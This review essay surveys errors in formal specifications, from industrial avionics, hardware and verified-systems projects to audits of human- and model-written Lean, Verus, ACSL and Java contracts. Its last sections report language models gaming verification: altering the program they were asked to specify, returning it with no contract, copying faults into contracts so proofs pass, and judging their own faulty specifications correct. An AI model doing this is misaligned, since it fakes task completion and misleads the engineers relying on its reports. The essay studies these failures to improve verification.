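The team found faults at every stage. While building the model, they repeatedly revised the English. Some sentences were wrong, but more often the team had to regroup sentences so that each group matched a part of the model. The model checker then found errors that simulation had missed. The team corrected sometimes the model and sometimes the formula, and carried the corrections back to the English.

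Miller and colleagues describe the errors in both the requirements and the model as "numerous", but they give no count for either. They also don't report how often a formula was wrong because someone mistranslated a correct requirement, and how often because the requirement itself was wrong.

In their main example, the formal specification accurately translated the English requirement, but the requirement itself was flawed. It said that pressing the heading switch shall select heading mode if that mode is not already selected. The model violated this in two ways. Another event arriving at the same instant could override the switch. The system also has two identical sides, one of which is usually on standby, and the standby side did not respond to the switch. The team added both exceptions to the requirement and then had to define which events take priority over others.

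The error was in the original English requirement, which was too strong. The engineers already knew that the standby side ignores the pilot, and Miller and colleagues doubt that writing this down was worth much. People who know a system well may leave out such facts because they seem too obvious to mention.

In other cases the formula was correct and the error was in the model. The model checker found ways for two modes to be active at once, or for none to be active when one had to be. Many of these errors involved inputs that changed at the same time, such as when the pilot pressed a switch just as the system captured a navigation signal. Any of 21 relevant inputs could change in the same step, which gives more than two million combinations, too many to examine by hand. The team solved the problem by ranking the inputs so that only the most important one took effect when they conflicted.

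A failed check shows only that the formula and the model disagree, so a person has to decide which one to change and may choose wrongly. In a later part of the project, the team tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always turns the guidance cues on or off. The proof failed because the switch has no effect in the model when the cues are on and the aircraft is flying too fast. The team added this exception to the statement, and the proof succeeded. They were looking for ignored inputs that might confuse pilots, and the exception documented one. A team under pressure to finish a proof could hide a hazard by adding the same kind of exception.

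This project is close to a safety engineer's own task because people from an avionics company wrote requirements for a type of system they knew, including safety requirements based on a hazard analysis, and turned them into formulas. However, the team included formal-methods researchers and had already used flight guidance as an example in several earlier studies, so an engineer formalizing requirements for the first time would probably need more corrections.

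### Vacuous passes at IBM

The Rockwell Collins team noticed errors because checks failed, but engineers have less reason to look again when a check succeeds. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) reports that in hardware verification at IBM, typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason, during the first verification runs on a new design. According to the IBM team, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surrounding hardware.

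To detect vacuity, the IBM method replaces part of a formula with something impossible to satisfy and runs the check again. In the robot-cell formula G(person → (stopped W reset)), the tool would replace everything after the arrow with "false". The resulting formula, G(person → false), is equivalent to G(¬person), meaning that nobody ever enters the cell. If the model satisfies this formula, the original requirement never had any effect.

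If the model violates the new formula, the model checker returns a trace in which somebody enters and, because the original formula passed, the arm obeys the requirement. Beer and colleagues call such a trace an "interesting witness". Engineers can inspect it to see whether the system satisfies the formula in the way they had in mind, so they have an example to examine after a successful check as well as after a failed one.

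The method would also work on the autopilot formula. Replacing the final "cues" with "false" gives AG((¬cues ∧ ¬autopilot) → AX ¬autopilot), which means that the autopilot can never come on from a state where both it and the cues are off. If the model satisfied this formula, the original requirement would not have been tested. Miller and colleagues describe no such check, so some of their 281 formulas could have passed vacuously without anyone noticing.

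Several parts of a longer formula could be irrelevant, so a thorough tool has to test each of them. Researchers later found algorithms that do this for CTL with very little extra computing time. Engineers can also look for vacuity before they have a design, by checking requirements against each other. For example, a requirement for what the car must do when the driver presses both pedals can never apply if another requirement is that the software never registers both pedals at once.

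A vacuity check would still accept a weak formula such as G(person → F stopped) if the model includes a person entering the cell.

The 20% figure also summarizes one group's experience rather than a controlled study. It combines mistakes in formulas with mistakes in the design and its environment, so the share of formulas that were vacuous because they were written incorrectly may be below 20%. Unlike most figures on specification errors, it comes from professional work on real hardware.

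### Sixteen bugs in systems with complete proofs

The IBM figure describes the start of a project, when engineers expect to find mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had already finished their proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent when messages get lost or a computer crashes.

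The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and the specifications, wrote tests, and used a program that duplicated or reordered network messages and produced disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also tried bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 in total:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
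|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A server could execute a duplicated request twice and still satisfy the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server lost data if it crashed while replacing a saved copy |

(The text of the paper mentions four bugs in the tools, but its list contains three, which agrees with the total of 16.)

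The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement to detect duplicate requests. If a client asks the system to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the message twice, most applications expect the counter to go up by 1, not 2. IronFleet's code detected duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the detection off, the program still passed verification.

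IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission and that the guarantee, as they understood it, did not cover duplicates, which the application could handle instead. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. If they remembered correctly, the specification matched what they meant, so it was not a misstatement. It could still mislead engineers who build on the system. Fonseca and colleagues, who are specialists, did not notice at first that the guarantee was missing.

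The Chapar bug was an obvious mistake. In an example program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message saying so. Another user who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The developers meant to check that the photo was not empty, but they checked the message instead. The program reached this line only after confirming what the message said, so the check could never fail. The developers accepted a one-word correction.

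Neither bug made the existing programs give wrong results, because the code did more than the specification required. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail only if the code is wrong and an error in the specification or the tools hides that fault. A weak specification can therefore go unnoticed for years, until someone changes the code and relies on the proof to catch mistakes.

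Fonseca and colleagues attributed two of the 16 problems to specifications, but the count depends on what a specification includes. Their definition includes assumptions about the environment, such as the network. Chapar's proof assumed reliable communication between servers, but the servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The researchers listed the resulting bugs under unverified code. They could equally have called them specification errors, because the proof relied on a false assumption about the network.

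The three research prototypes differ greatly from industrial safety systems, and their developers were experts in formal methods. A safety engineer may know the physical environment better than these developers knew the behaviour of networks and disks, which should help in stating assumptions about it. But the engineer would probably find it harder than the developers did to notice what a long specification leaves out.

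### Finding code that no proof depends on

Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for missing requirements by disabling randomly chosen pieces of a program's code and running the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak. On three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that turned off duplicate detection without failing verification.

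Engineers at Amazon have a cheaper method. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, describe a check for programs written in Dafny. The verifier proves a statement by showing that its opposite leads to a contradiction. The solver that does this can also list the assumptions and lines of code that it used to reach the contradiction. Tomb and Joshi call anything missing from this list "uncovered". What an engineer should conclude depends on what is uncovered:

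- **A statement to be proved:** the proof succeeded vacuously, usually because the assumptions contradict each other.
- **An assumption, such as a precondition:** the proof doesn't need it, so the engineer may be able to remove it.
- **A line of code:** either the specification places no constraint on it or the program can never reach it.

In one example, a function that searches part of a list is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. A program calls it with positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. The verifier therefore assumes something impossible, which lets it prove anything, including that a list containing only 42 and 43 has 45 at the returned position. By default, Dafny would report success, but with the new check it warns that the assumptions are contradictory.

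In another example, the specification of a binary search requires a sorted list but places no condition on the result. Dafny proves only that the search never reads outside the list. The check shows that this proof depends on neither the sorting requirement nor the lines that return the answer, so the function could return any number and still pass.

A check like this would probably have exposed the mistake in Chapar's photo program, because the faulty statement did not depend on the photo. The IronFleet omission might have been harder to find. IronFleet's specification did not require duplicate detection, but an intermediate description of the protocol included it, and the code had to match that description. To turn detection off, Fonseca and colleagues had to make matching changes to the code and the description. A tool that only compares the code with the intermediate description would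 treat the detection code as necessary.

Tomb and Joshi tested the method on four Dafny code bases with almost 23,000 proof goals and got 707 warnings. About three-quarters concerned unnecessary assumptions or intermediate steps, which are untidy but not dangerous. Of the rest, 69 came from a contradiction in the background rules that Dafny adds to every proof. The contradiction was the most serious specification mistake they found, and none of the programmers whose code it affected had written it. Another 17 warnings marked places where programmers had deliberately assumed something false to skip a difficult proof.

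The check increased total verification time by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few very difficult proofs. The median change ranged from 4% faster to 6% slower. The check also made some proofs less stable. When the researchers repeatedly made small changes that should not have affected the result, the check raised the number of failed proofs from 18 to 85 on one code base and from 13 to 42 on another. An older method, which tries to prove an impossible statement at many points in the program, produced 2,897 warnings on a code base where the new check produced 78.

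Coverage can still miss errors. The solver's list may include lines that the proof did not need, so real gaps can escape detection, as Tomb and Joshi acknowledge. A line can also be needed to prove the wrong requirement. If a contract says a pump must stop at 90°C when the engineer meant 80°C, every line that handles the 90°C limit will count as covered.

### What Bosch engineers find difficult

Some specification errors appear only when engineers compare several specifications. Suppose a braking system must respond within 100 milliseconds. If the sensor's specification allows 40 milliseconds, the controller's 50 and the actuator's 30, each may look reasonable, but together they allow 120, which exceeds the system's limit.

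Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). The engineers reported difficulty finding inconsistent specifications, understanding formal notation and keeping the specifications of parts consistent with those of the whole system. Most still thought formal verification could make systems safer.

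Another 13 Bosch engineers, all familiar with formal methods, tried a tool that explains failed checks. A model checker normally reports a failure as a list of states and variable values. The tool highlights the values that matter and names the components and requirements that conflict. Most participants found the explanation easier and quicker to understand than the raw output. The study had no control group, and every participant saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the problem twice.

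The survey respondents were practising engineers on safety-critical car systems, so they resemble the people who would formalize safety requirements more closely than students do. But the survey measured their opinions rather than how many inconsistent specifications they had written or overlooked, and people cannot report errors they never noticed. The explanation tool helps only after a check has failed, so it would not help an engineer whose specification passes because it is too weak.

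### Why these counts are not error rates

Calculating an error rate requires the number of specifications examined and the number that were wrong. Miller and colleagues checked 281 formulas but don't say how many they corrected. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, two of them in specifications, but don't say how many separate requirements the three systems' specifications contained. Two out of 16 is the share of discovered bugs that were in specifications, not the chance that a specification is wrong.

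The number of formulas can also be misleading, because some may follow from others. Miller and colleagues print six formulas about the lights that show which mode is active. One states exactly when these lights must be on if that side of the system is in use, and four of the others follow logically from it. If an engineer got the general formula right, the four specific ones would add nothing to the specification, but they would count as four more successes. The repetition is still useful in practice, since a specific formula may catch a fault that a badly written general one misses.

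The counts also include only errors that people discovered. Model checking exposes formulas that are too strong more readily than formulas that are too weak, so overly weak formulas are probably underrepresented among the errors found at Rockwell Collins.

Fonseca and colleagues were looking for weak specifications, and knew to ask about duplicates because applications generally expect a system to handle them. An outside auditor would be less likely to notice a missing requirement that applies to only one machine, such as one about how far a particular robot arm coasts after a stop command.

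Error counts also depend on the stage of the project. IBM's 20% figure comes from first runs, before engineers had fixed anything. Amazon's code had already been through development, and only about 170 warnings there involved contradictory assumptions, some of them deliberate. Hardware formulas and Dafny programs differ too much to compare directly, but a finished project will normally show fewer errors than its engineers originally made.

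### Errors that formalization brought to light

Despite these cases, engineers still have reason to translate requirements from English into formal specifications. The heading-switch requirement was already too strong in English, and translating it exposed the problem. The model checker also found unsafe combinations of inputs that Miller and colleagues had not tried in their extensive simulations. They write that without formal verification they could never have convinced themselves that the system was safe when several inputs changed at once.

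Work on spacecraft gives similar results. Ampo, Hamilton and several colleagues describe three projects in which teams formally modelled the requirements for fault protection, the part of a spacecraft that detects and responds to failures. The teams modelled the requirements while they were still changing and used what they learned to improve the English versions. In all three projects, they judged the modelling a cost-effective addition to the existing reviews and tests.

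The distributed systems also benefited from verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified implementations of the protocols that keep the computers consistent, and found none. They found 12 such bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But these protocols are notoriously difficult to implement, so three implementations with no known protocol bugs are good evidence that the proofs helped.

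None of these projects had a comparison group that spent the same time carefully rereading the English, so nobody knows how much of the improvement required logic. The Rockwell Collins team corrected many sentences while still building the model, before any proof. Building the model took several weeks, but translating a requirement took minutes, so teams that already model their designs could look for the same kinds of error with little extra work.

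## An audit of 161 human-written specifications in Lean

No error rate can be calculated from the industrial projects, but in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked all 161 specifications in CLEVER, a benchmark of small programming problems whose specifications people had written in Lean. They judged 80 arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings.

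### How people wrote the specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can write programs and prove them correct. The team started from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises such as computing the area of a triangle, and left out three that they could not express well in Lean. Each entry has an English description, some example inputs and outputs, and a Lean specification of what a correct program returns. Writing a specification took 25 minutes on average, and the team spent another 15 minutes per problem reviewing each other's work.

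The team knew the danger of weak specifications and criticised an earlier benchmark in which a program that always returned 0 satisfied a machine-written specification. But their specifications also could not reveal how to write the program, because an AI system taking the test could copy the answer. For adding x and y, they wrote "result − x − y = 0" instead of "result = x + y". In general they chose conditions that Lean cannot simply run, so nobody could feed an example into a specification and get a yes or no.

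An AI system taking the test writes its own specification from the English and proves it equivalent to the hidden reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In 2025, no system that Thakur and colleagues tried completed all four steps on more than one problem.

### How attempts at proof exposed the faults

Sosso and colleagues gave the test to three AI agent systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could run Lean, read its error messages and try again. The comparison of specifications worked like this:

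1. An agent wrote a specification from the English description without seeing the reference.
2. A fresh agent received both specifications and tried to prove them equivalent.
3. If they were not equivalent, the agent had to explain why, with a rigorous argument such as an input on which they disagree.
4. It then compared both with the English and the examples, and reported that one of them was wrong or that both were fair readings.

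The final verdicts came from the Claude system's runs, and an entry counted as faulty if any run found a fault in the reference. Sosso and colleagues inspected this work and sent the findings to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed them one by one. The reviewers saw the arguments, so the review was not blind, but they had good reason to object to weak ones. One or both of the other two systems, which did not contribute to the verdicts, flagged the reference in 77 of the 81 entries that the audit called faulty (the 80, plus one with a faulty helper function) and in 8 of the remaining 80.

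The agents also tried to prove programs correct against the references, which is closer to how an engineer uses a specification. This exposed only about half of the faults. Claude reported that the specification was faulty for 44 of the 81 faulty entries, but for 34 others it produced a program and a valid proof. A specification that is too weak is easy to satisfy, so the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the specification.

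### Eighty faulty references

Of the other 81 entries, 65 had a reference specification that Claude proved equivalent to one it wrote itself. In 13, the two specifications expressed different but fair readings of the English. One entry had the faulty helper function, and for the remaining two Claude never produced a valid specification.

The table groups the errors in the 80 faulty references. Five references contain two types of error, so the numbers add up to 85.

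| Error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" confused with "if … then" | 15 | For the remainder of a division by p, no answer is acceptable when p is 0 |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Any number is acceptable as the area of a triangle |
| "For all" covering inputs on which the condition cannot hold | 7 | No answer is acceptable if the input text is malformed |
| Clause that is trivially true | 5 | The output need not be the longest string in the list |
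| Whole-number subtraction or division that loses information | 4 | Several answers are acceptable for a product of factorials |
| Reading beyond the end of a list, where Lean supplies a default value | 4 | An empty string appears to contain a vowel |
| Wrong type of number | 3 | A list must have a negative length |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The program must decrypt a message instead of encrypting it |
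| Missing condition or special case | 12 | Digits of a binary number need not be 0 or 1 |
| Unnecessary condition | 2 | A rounded result must be more precise than its rounding allows |

Sosso and colleagues call the first seven types pitfalls of writing in Lean. These pitfalls affected 48 of the 80 references. The last three types are errors about what the program should do. They affected 34 references, including two that also had a Lean pitfall.

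### Two references that are too weak

Entry 72 asks for a program that returns true exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. The reference has four clauses:

- result → palindrome
- result → sum ≤ w
- ¬palindrome → ¬result
- ¬(sum ≤ w) → ¬result

The third clause restates the first, and the fourth repeats the second. All of them limit when the answer may be true, but none requires it to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies the specification. A gas alarm specification with the same flaw would allow an alarm that never sounds.

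Thakur and colleagues presented this specification in their paper as an improvement on a shorter one, result ↔ (palindrome ∧ sum ≤ w), where ↔ means "if and only if". They avoided the shorter version, which was correct, because a program could copy it, and the replacement lost half of its meaning. CLEVER also includes a complete proof that a program satisfies this entry's specification, one of only four such proofs in the collection.

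The triangle specification failed because of its brackets. *CLEVER*'s published data give it as follows, for a side a and a height h:

a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 × result) / a = h)

The writer evidently meant two separate rules, one for a side of zero and one for every other side. But Lean groups ∧ before →, so everything after the first arrow applies only when a is 0. For a side of 5 and a height of 3, the area should be 7.5, but the specification accepts any result. The correct version needs one more pair of brackets: (a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 × result) / a = h). A vacuity check like the one at IBM could have caught this, because replacing the height condition with "false" leaves the meaning unchanged.

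### A reference that contradicts its own example

The task in entry 62 is to differentiate a polynomial given as a list of coefficients. In the first example, the input is [3, 1, 2, 4, 5], which stands for 3 + x + 2x² + 4x³ + 5x⁴, and the output is [1, 4, 12, 20].

The reference specification requires the output to be one item shorter than the input, which fits the example. It also requires the output to equal a list produced by a helper function, and that list is as long as the input. No list can have both lengths, so the specification is too strong and rejects every answer, including the one in its own example.

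The contradiction went undetected because the authors completed proofs for so few entries. They had also written tests, but these ran only the program, not the specification.

### Why random testing found fewer faults

Property-based testing software generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for them. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study by Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026) that applied this method to CLEVER's specifications and flagged 18 entries, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak. Another group randomly tested specifications together with programs and found counterexamples for 10.

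The gap between 18 and 80 is probably due to two limitations of testing. A tester has to evaluate the specification on concrete values, which CLEVER's style makes difficult. Random inputs may also miss the few cases that matter, such as division by 0 or an empty string, whereas an agent attempting a proof has to deal with every input.

The expected answers used in tests can also be wrong. CLEVER's data give 15 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20, but the correct median is 8, halfway between the two middle values. The Lean specification is wrong in a different way. It defines the median as the midpoint between the smallest and largest values, which here is 495. Comparing the specification with its test would have shown that they conflict, but somebody would still have had to notice that both were wrong.

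### What one reference cannot settle

On the 13 entries with more than one fair reading, CLEVER's scoring rejects specifications that are consistent with the English. One problem is to determine whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For a list with only one number, the reference accepts either answer, but Claude's specification required "false". More than half of the differences that Sosso and colleagues classified concerned which inputs count as valid. Safety engineers face the same question when they decide what a controller should do with a sensor reading outside its normal range.

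In another case, neither the English description nor the examples mentioned a tolerance that the problem needed. The problem asks for a point at which a polynomial equals zero. Claude required an exact answer, while the reference accepted one that brings the polynomial within a millionth of zero. The program must return a fraction, and no fraction makes x³ + 2 exactly zero, so only the approximate version is achievable. Someone who knew how the program would represent numbers could have supplied the tolerance, much as a domain expert would.

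When asked for several readings, Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications for the 105 entries where its previous run had not matched the reference. Most of those references were faulty, so a good specification could not match them. At least one alternative matched the reference in only nine of the 24 entries where the reference was sound.

*VERINA* (2025), a rival benchmark, had already objected that CLEVER's scoring assumes a sound and complete reference. The audit shows that the scoring can also accept faulty specifications. In three cases, an agent's specification was equivalent to the reference because both contained the same mistake.

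In two others, the equivalence was vacuous. CLEVER's theorem states that a program satisfies one specification on every input if and only if it satisfies the other on every input. If each specification has an input for which no answer is acceptable, no program satisfies either, and the theorem is true however much the specifications differ on other inputs. Sosso and colleagues propose comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring, for each specification, a program that satisfies it.

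### The agents' own specifications

The agents' specifications did poorly when compared with the references and very well when the agents judged them against the English:

| System | Entries with a specification judged valid | Entries with a specification proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

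"Valid" here means that Claude, which wrote the specification, later judged it a fair reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected Claude's work, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on its own reference specifications. While writing programs for its specifications, Claude sometimes found faults that its earlier comparison had missed, so 98.8% may be too high.

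The figures also count an entry as a success for a system if any of its runs succeeded. Claude had up to three runs per entry and the others had two. On its first run, which used only the English description, Claude's specifications were judged valid for 91.3% of entries. Guidelines and example answers raised this to 97.5% on the second run.

The figures of half for people and about 1% for Claude are not comparable error rates. A reference counted as faulty if any run reported a fault, while an entry counted as a success for the agent if any run produced a good specification. The people also had to hide the program from view, and the agents did not.

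People's errors came mostly from Lean behaving in ways they didn't expect, while nearly all of Claude's were about meaning, especially missing constraints. Automatic warnings about suspicious brackets would therefore have been much more useful to people than to Claude.

### Errors in specifications written by models

A second review covered model-written specifications. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce Lean specifications and programs for about 3,000 problems from the programming site LeetCode. Kimi-K3 wrote and repaired them, while DeepSeek models planned the work and judged the results. A researcher on the team with Lean experience then compared the specifications for 300 of the problems with the English descriptions, without help from any model.

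This review found errors in 21 problems, and a later attempt to prove a program correct exposed one more. About half of these 22 had a faulty program and the rest a faulty specification, so the error rate for specifications was around 4%. These errors remained after the specifications had passed tests and automated judges, with up to 18 rounds of repair for each part. The rate is not comparable with CLEVER's 50%, because the problems, the checks and the methods of looking for errors all differed.

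Each specification contained two versions of the postcondition. One stated in logic what a correct answer is, and the other was a short program that could check an answer. Wang and colleagues proved that the two versions agreed on every valid input. Nine of the specifications that the reviewer found wrong already had such a proof.

This is possible because the proof compares the two versions only with each other. Suppose the English asks for a list in which every number is larger than the one before, but the model wrongly allows equal neighbours in the logical version and then derives the checking program from it. Both versions accept 1, 2, 2, 3, and a proof that they agree is correct even though both are wrong. In CLEVER, the agent wrote its specification without seeing the reference, so a misunderstanding was less likely to appear in both.

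The proofs did catch two errors that the reviewer, an experienced reader, had missed. In one, the model wrote a clause of the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B". Lean groups this as (i < n → A) ↔ B, although it looks like a requirement that A and B agree for every i below n. As a result, the postcondition rejected every answer. Missing brackets of the same kind caused 12 of the errors in CLEVER, so neither models nor human reviewers can be relied on to notice them.

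Wang and colleagues later had two experts review 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks, all written by models the team had trained. Ten were wrong. Every error was in the precondition, usually because it left out an input limit stated in the English.

### How far benchmark writers resemble safety engineers

The people who wrote CLEVER's specifications knew Lean well enough to build a benchmark in it, and problems such as finding the area of a triangle are easy to understand. Lack of domain knowledge therefore explains few of their errors. This makes the audit useful evidence about formalization itself, because it shows that people can know exactly what a program should do, have a colleague review their work, and still write a specification that describes different behavior.

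A safety engineer new to Lean would probably make Lean-specific mistakes at least as often. Other notations prevent some of these mistakes. LTL, for example, has no subtraction that stops at zero, and a restricted language such as FRET's supplies the brackets. The 34 references with errors of meaning are more worrying for an engineer using a different notation, because it is possible to write "smallest" for "largest" or forget a special case in any notation.

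Other features of the benchmark probably raised the error rate. The writers were translating someone else's sentences, spent about 40 minutes on each problem including review, and knew that nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. They also rarely used their specifications to verify anything.

The problems were also much easier than most safety requirements. Each concerned a single short function and came with examples of correct answers. An engineer specifying a braking system would have to state assumptions about sensors, delays and the physical environment. None of the problems involved these, so the audit cannot show how often such assumptions are wrong.

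The audit's method could transfer to safety requirements more easily than its error rate. A safety team could have an agent formalize a requirement independently and then try to prove its version equivalent to the engineer's. If the two versions differed, the engineer could say which behaviour was intended. In the audit, a typical proof attempt by Claude cost $1.17 and took about seven minutes.

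## Language models translating requirements on their own

In the CLEVER audit, the agents' specifications looked nearly perfect when a model judged them. Other 2026 studies scored model-written specifications with tests and proofs, and most of those scores were much lower. In each study, a model wrote the specification and nobody corrected it before scoring.

### Tests that a specification must reject

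*Verus-SpecGym* uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. A model reads each problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. It can run the verifier on three sample cases and revise its work, within limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The two conditions must then give the right verdict on all of the roughly 230 tests for each problem.

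There are four kinds of test, one for each way a contract can be wrong. Suppose a program must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. The precondition might wrongly reject lists with repeated numbers or accept unsorted lists. The postcondition might wrongly forbid −1 or accept any place where the number occurs instead of only the first.

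Realistic wrong answers are hard to invent, so the researchers collected them from Codeforces "hacks", in which contestants try to break each other's programs by submitting awkward inputs. The precondition should reject inputs that the site ruled invalid, and the postcondition should reject wrong answers that programs gave to valid inputs.

| Model | Problems passed, counting only what a contract must accept | Problems passed, all tests |
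|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | 22% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts that accepted every correct example also accepted at least one incorrect example. A test set of only correct examples would have missed all of these errors.

The scores also measure how well a model can use Verus. The last three models failed mostly because their contracts did not compile. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only about two-thirds of the individual tests of each kind, including the easy ones, which suggests that many of its runs ended without a usable contract. At least one model succeeded on 86% or more of the problems, which means that few of them were impossible.

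Misunderstanding the problem explains only some of the failures. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 of 187 problems when asked for an ordinary Python program, even though it had written a wrong specification for every one of them. Each problem had a single correct output per input.

The model's reviews of its own work were also unreliable. When given 191 of its specifications that had compiled but failed a test, it marked 49 of them, about a quarter, as correct. The result covers only faulty specifications, so it doesn't show how many good ones the model would have rejected.

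Contest problems are in some ways easier to translate than safety requirements. They specify the permitted inputs and include examples, because contestants complain about ambiguity. But their algorithms are often harder than anything in an interlock. All six models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current models probably score higher.

### A faulty program beside the requirement

An engineer who asks a model for a specification often already has the program, and the program may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They used 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers.

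GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each received the English requirement and one program, with no hint about whether the program was correct. Each wrote a contract in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program satisfied the contract.

The proof should fail if the program is faulty. It can still succeed if the contract is too weak to expose the fault, or if the model has copied the fault into the contract. Suppose a heater must switch off at 60°C, but the program switches it off at 70°C. If the model copies 70°C from the program into the contract, the verifier proves that the faulty program meets the contract.

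The table combines the three models and gives percentages of all attempts.

| Kind of program | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs proved | Faulty programs proved, with the fault labelled as copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branches | 60% | 28% | 16% |
| Branches, no loops | 54% | 18% | 11% |
| Single loops | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Nested loops | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| All | 18% | 7% | 4% |

The overall figure of 7% is low mainly because Frama-C could rarely prove anything about programs with loops. Among the simplest programs, it verified more than a quarter of the faulty ones. Much safety logic is this simple, with a few comparisons and no loops. Better proof tools could make the problem worse for longer programs, because more of the bad contracts would verify.

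A proof was still evidence that the program was correct, though far from the certainty people expect of formal verification. The pipeline produced proofs for correct programs about 2.7 times as often as for faulty ones, and about seven times as often with GPT-5.5.

The 4% for copied faults is less reliable than the 7%. To tell copied faults from weak contracts, Wang and colleagues ran each program on up to 40 tests and recorded whether it broke the contract. As the paper describes the rule, a contract that reproduced the fault exactly would accept everything the program did, and so would count as weak instead of copied. The researchers also read 150 contracts and judged that the code had misled the model in 48 and that 27 were weak, so copying seems to be more common. Another 14% of attempts failed verification even though the contract accepted most of the program's wrong answers in the tests.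 Some of those contracts may also copy the fault, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program satisfied them.

Only 25% of attempts on faulty programs produced a contract that the tests classified as correct, and the three models scored within two points of each other. Another 36% produced invalid ACSL, and 18% could not be classified. Most of the unclassifiable contracts came from GPT-5.5, which tended to write elaborate contracts that the test software couldn't handle, so its true score may be higher. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, so these are not the best results they could give.

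#### Why verification favours copying

On the correct programs, the models' contracts verified 23% of the time when the models were given only the code, and 18% when they were also given the requirement. The contracts verified 9% of the time when the models were given the requirement but only the function's name and inputs from the code.

For example, one problem defines a diamond of cells that grows by a ring at each step, and asks how many cells the nth diamond has. The program returns 2n(n−1)+1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied that formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the diamond step by step, as the English does, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the program matched this definition. The second contract is closer to the requirement and is the only one of the two that could have exposed a wrong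 formula, but a tool that keeps whichever contract verifies would discard it.

Wang and colleagues tried to counter this by having the model reason about the requirement before it saw the code, but that alone changed almost nothing. They then added rounds of repair, in which the model could leave a proof failing if the contract seemed right. This raised the share of correct contracts for faulty programs from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5's number of correct contracts, however, fell slightly during the repair rounds, from 256 to 251.

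Informal reasoning worked better for simply finding faulty programs. Using the HoarePrompt method, GPT-5.5 described in English what the program does at each point, then compared that with the requirement. On 557 programs, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs was 91%. Treating a Frama-C proof as "correct" and anything else as "faulty" would give GPT-5.5 about 61% by the same measure, based on the study's main results. Most of the gap between 91% and 61% comes from correct programs that Frama-C couldn't prove. The paper reports 26% rather than 61% because it also counts a faulty program as misjudged when its proof failed for the wrong reason.

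### What a verifier or type checker accepts

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Java methods rather than English requirements. Names that hinted at the methods' purpose were removed, and the models wrote contracts describing what the code does. This can't measure whether a contract matches anyone's intent, but it shows how little a contract can contain and still be accepted by a verifier.

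A verifier reported no errors in a model's specification of a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged, but the specification had two faults. Its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a program that always returned "Q" would satisfy it. Its precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

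The researchers tested three published methods of generating contracts with six models, and the verifier accepted 14,187 of the outputs. Of these, 23% had no postcondition, and in 6% the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. With one combination of prompt and model, all 255 accepted outputs for one benchmark were the original program with no contract added.

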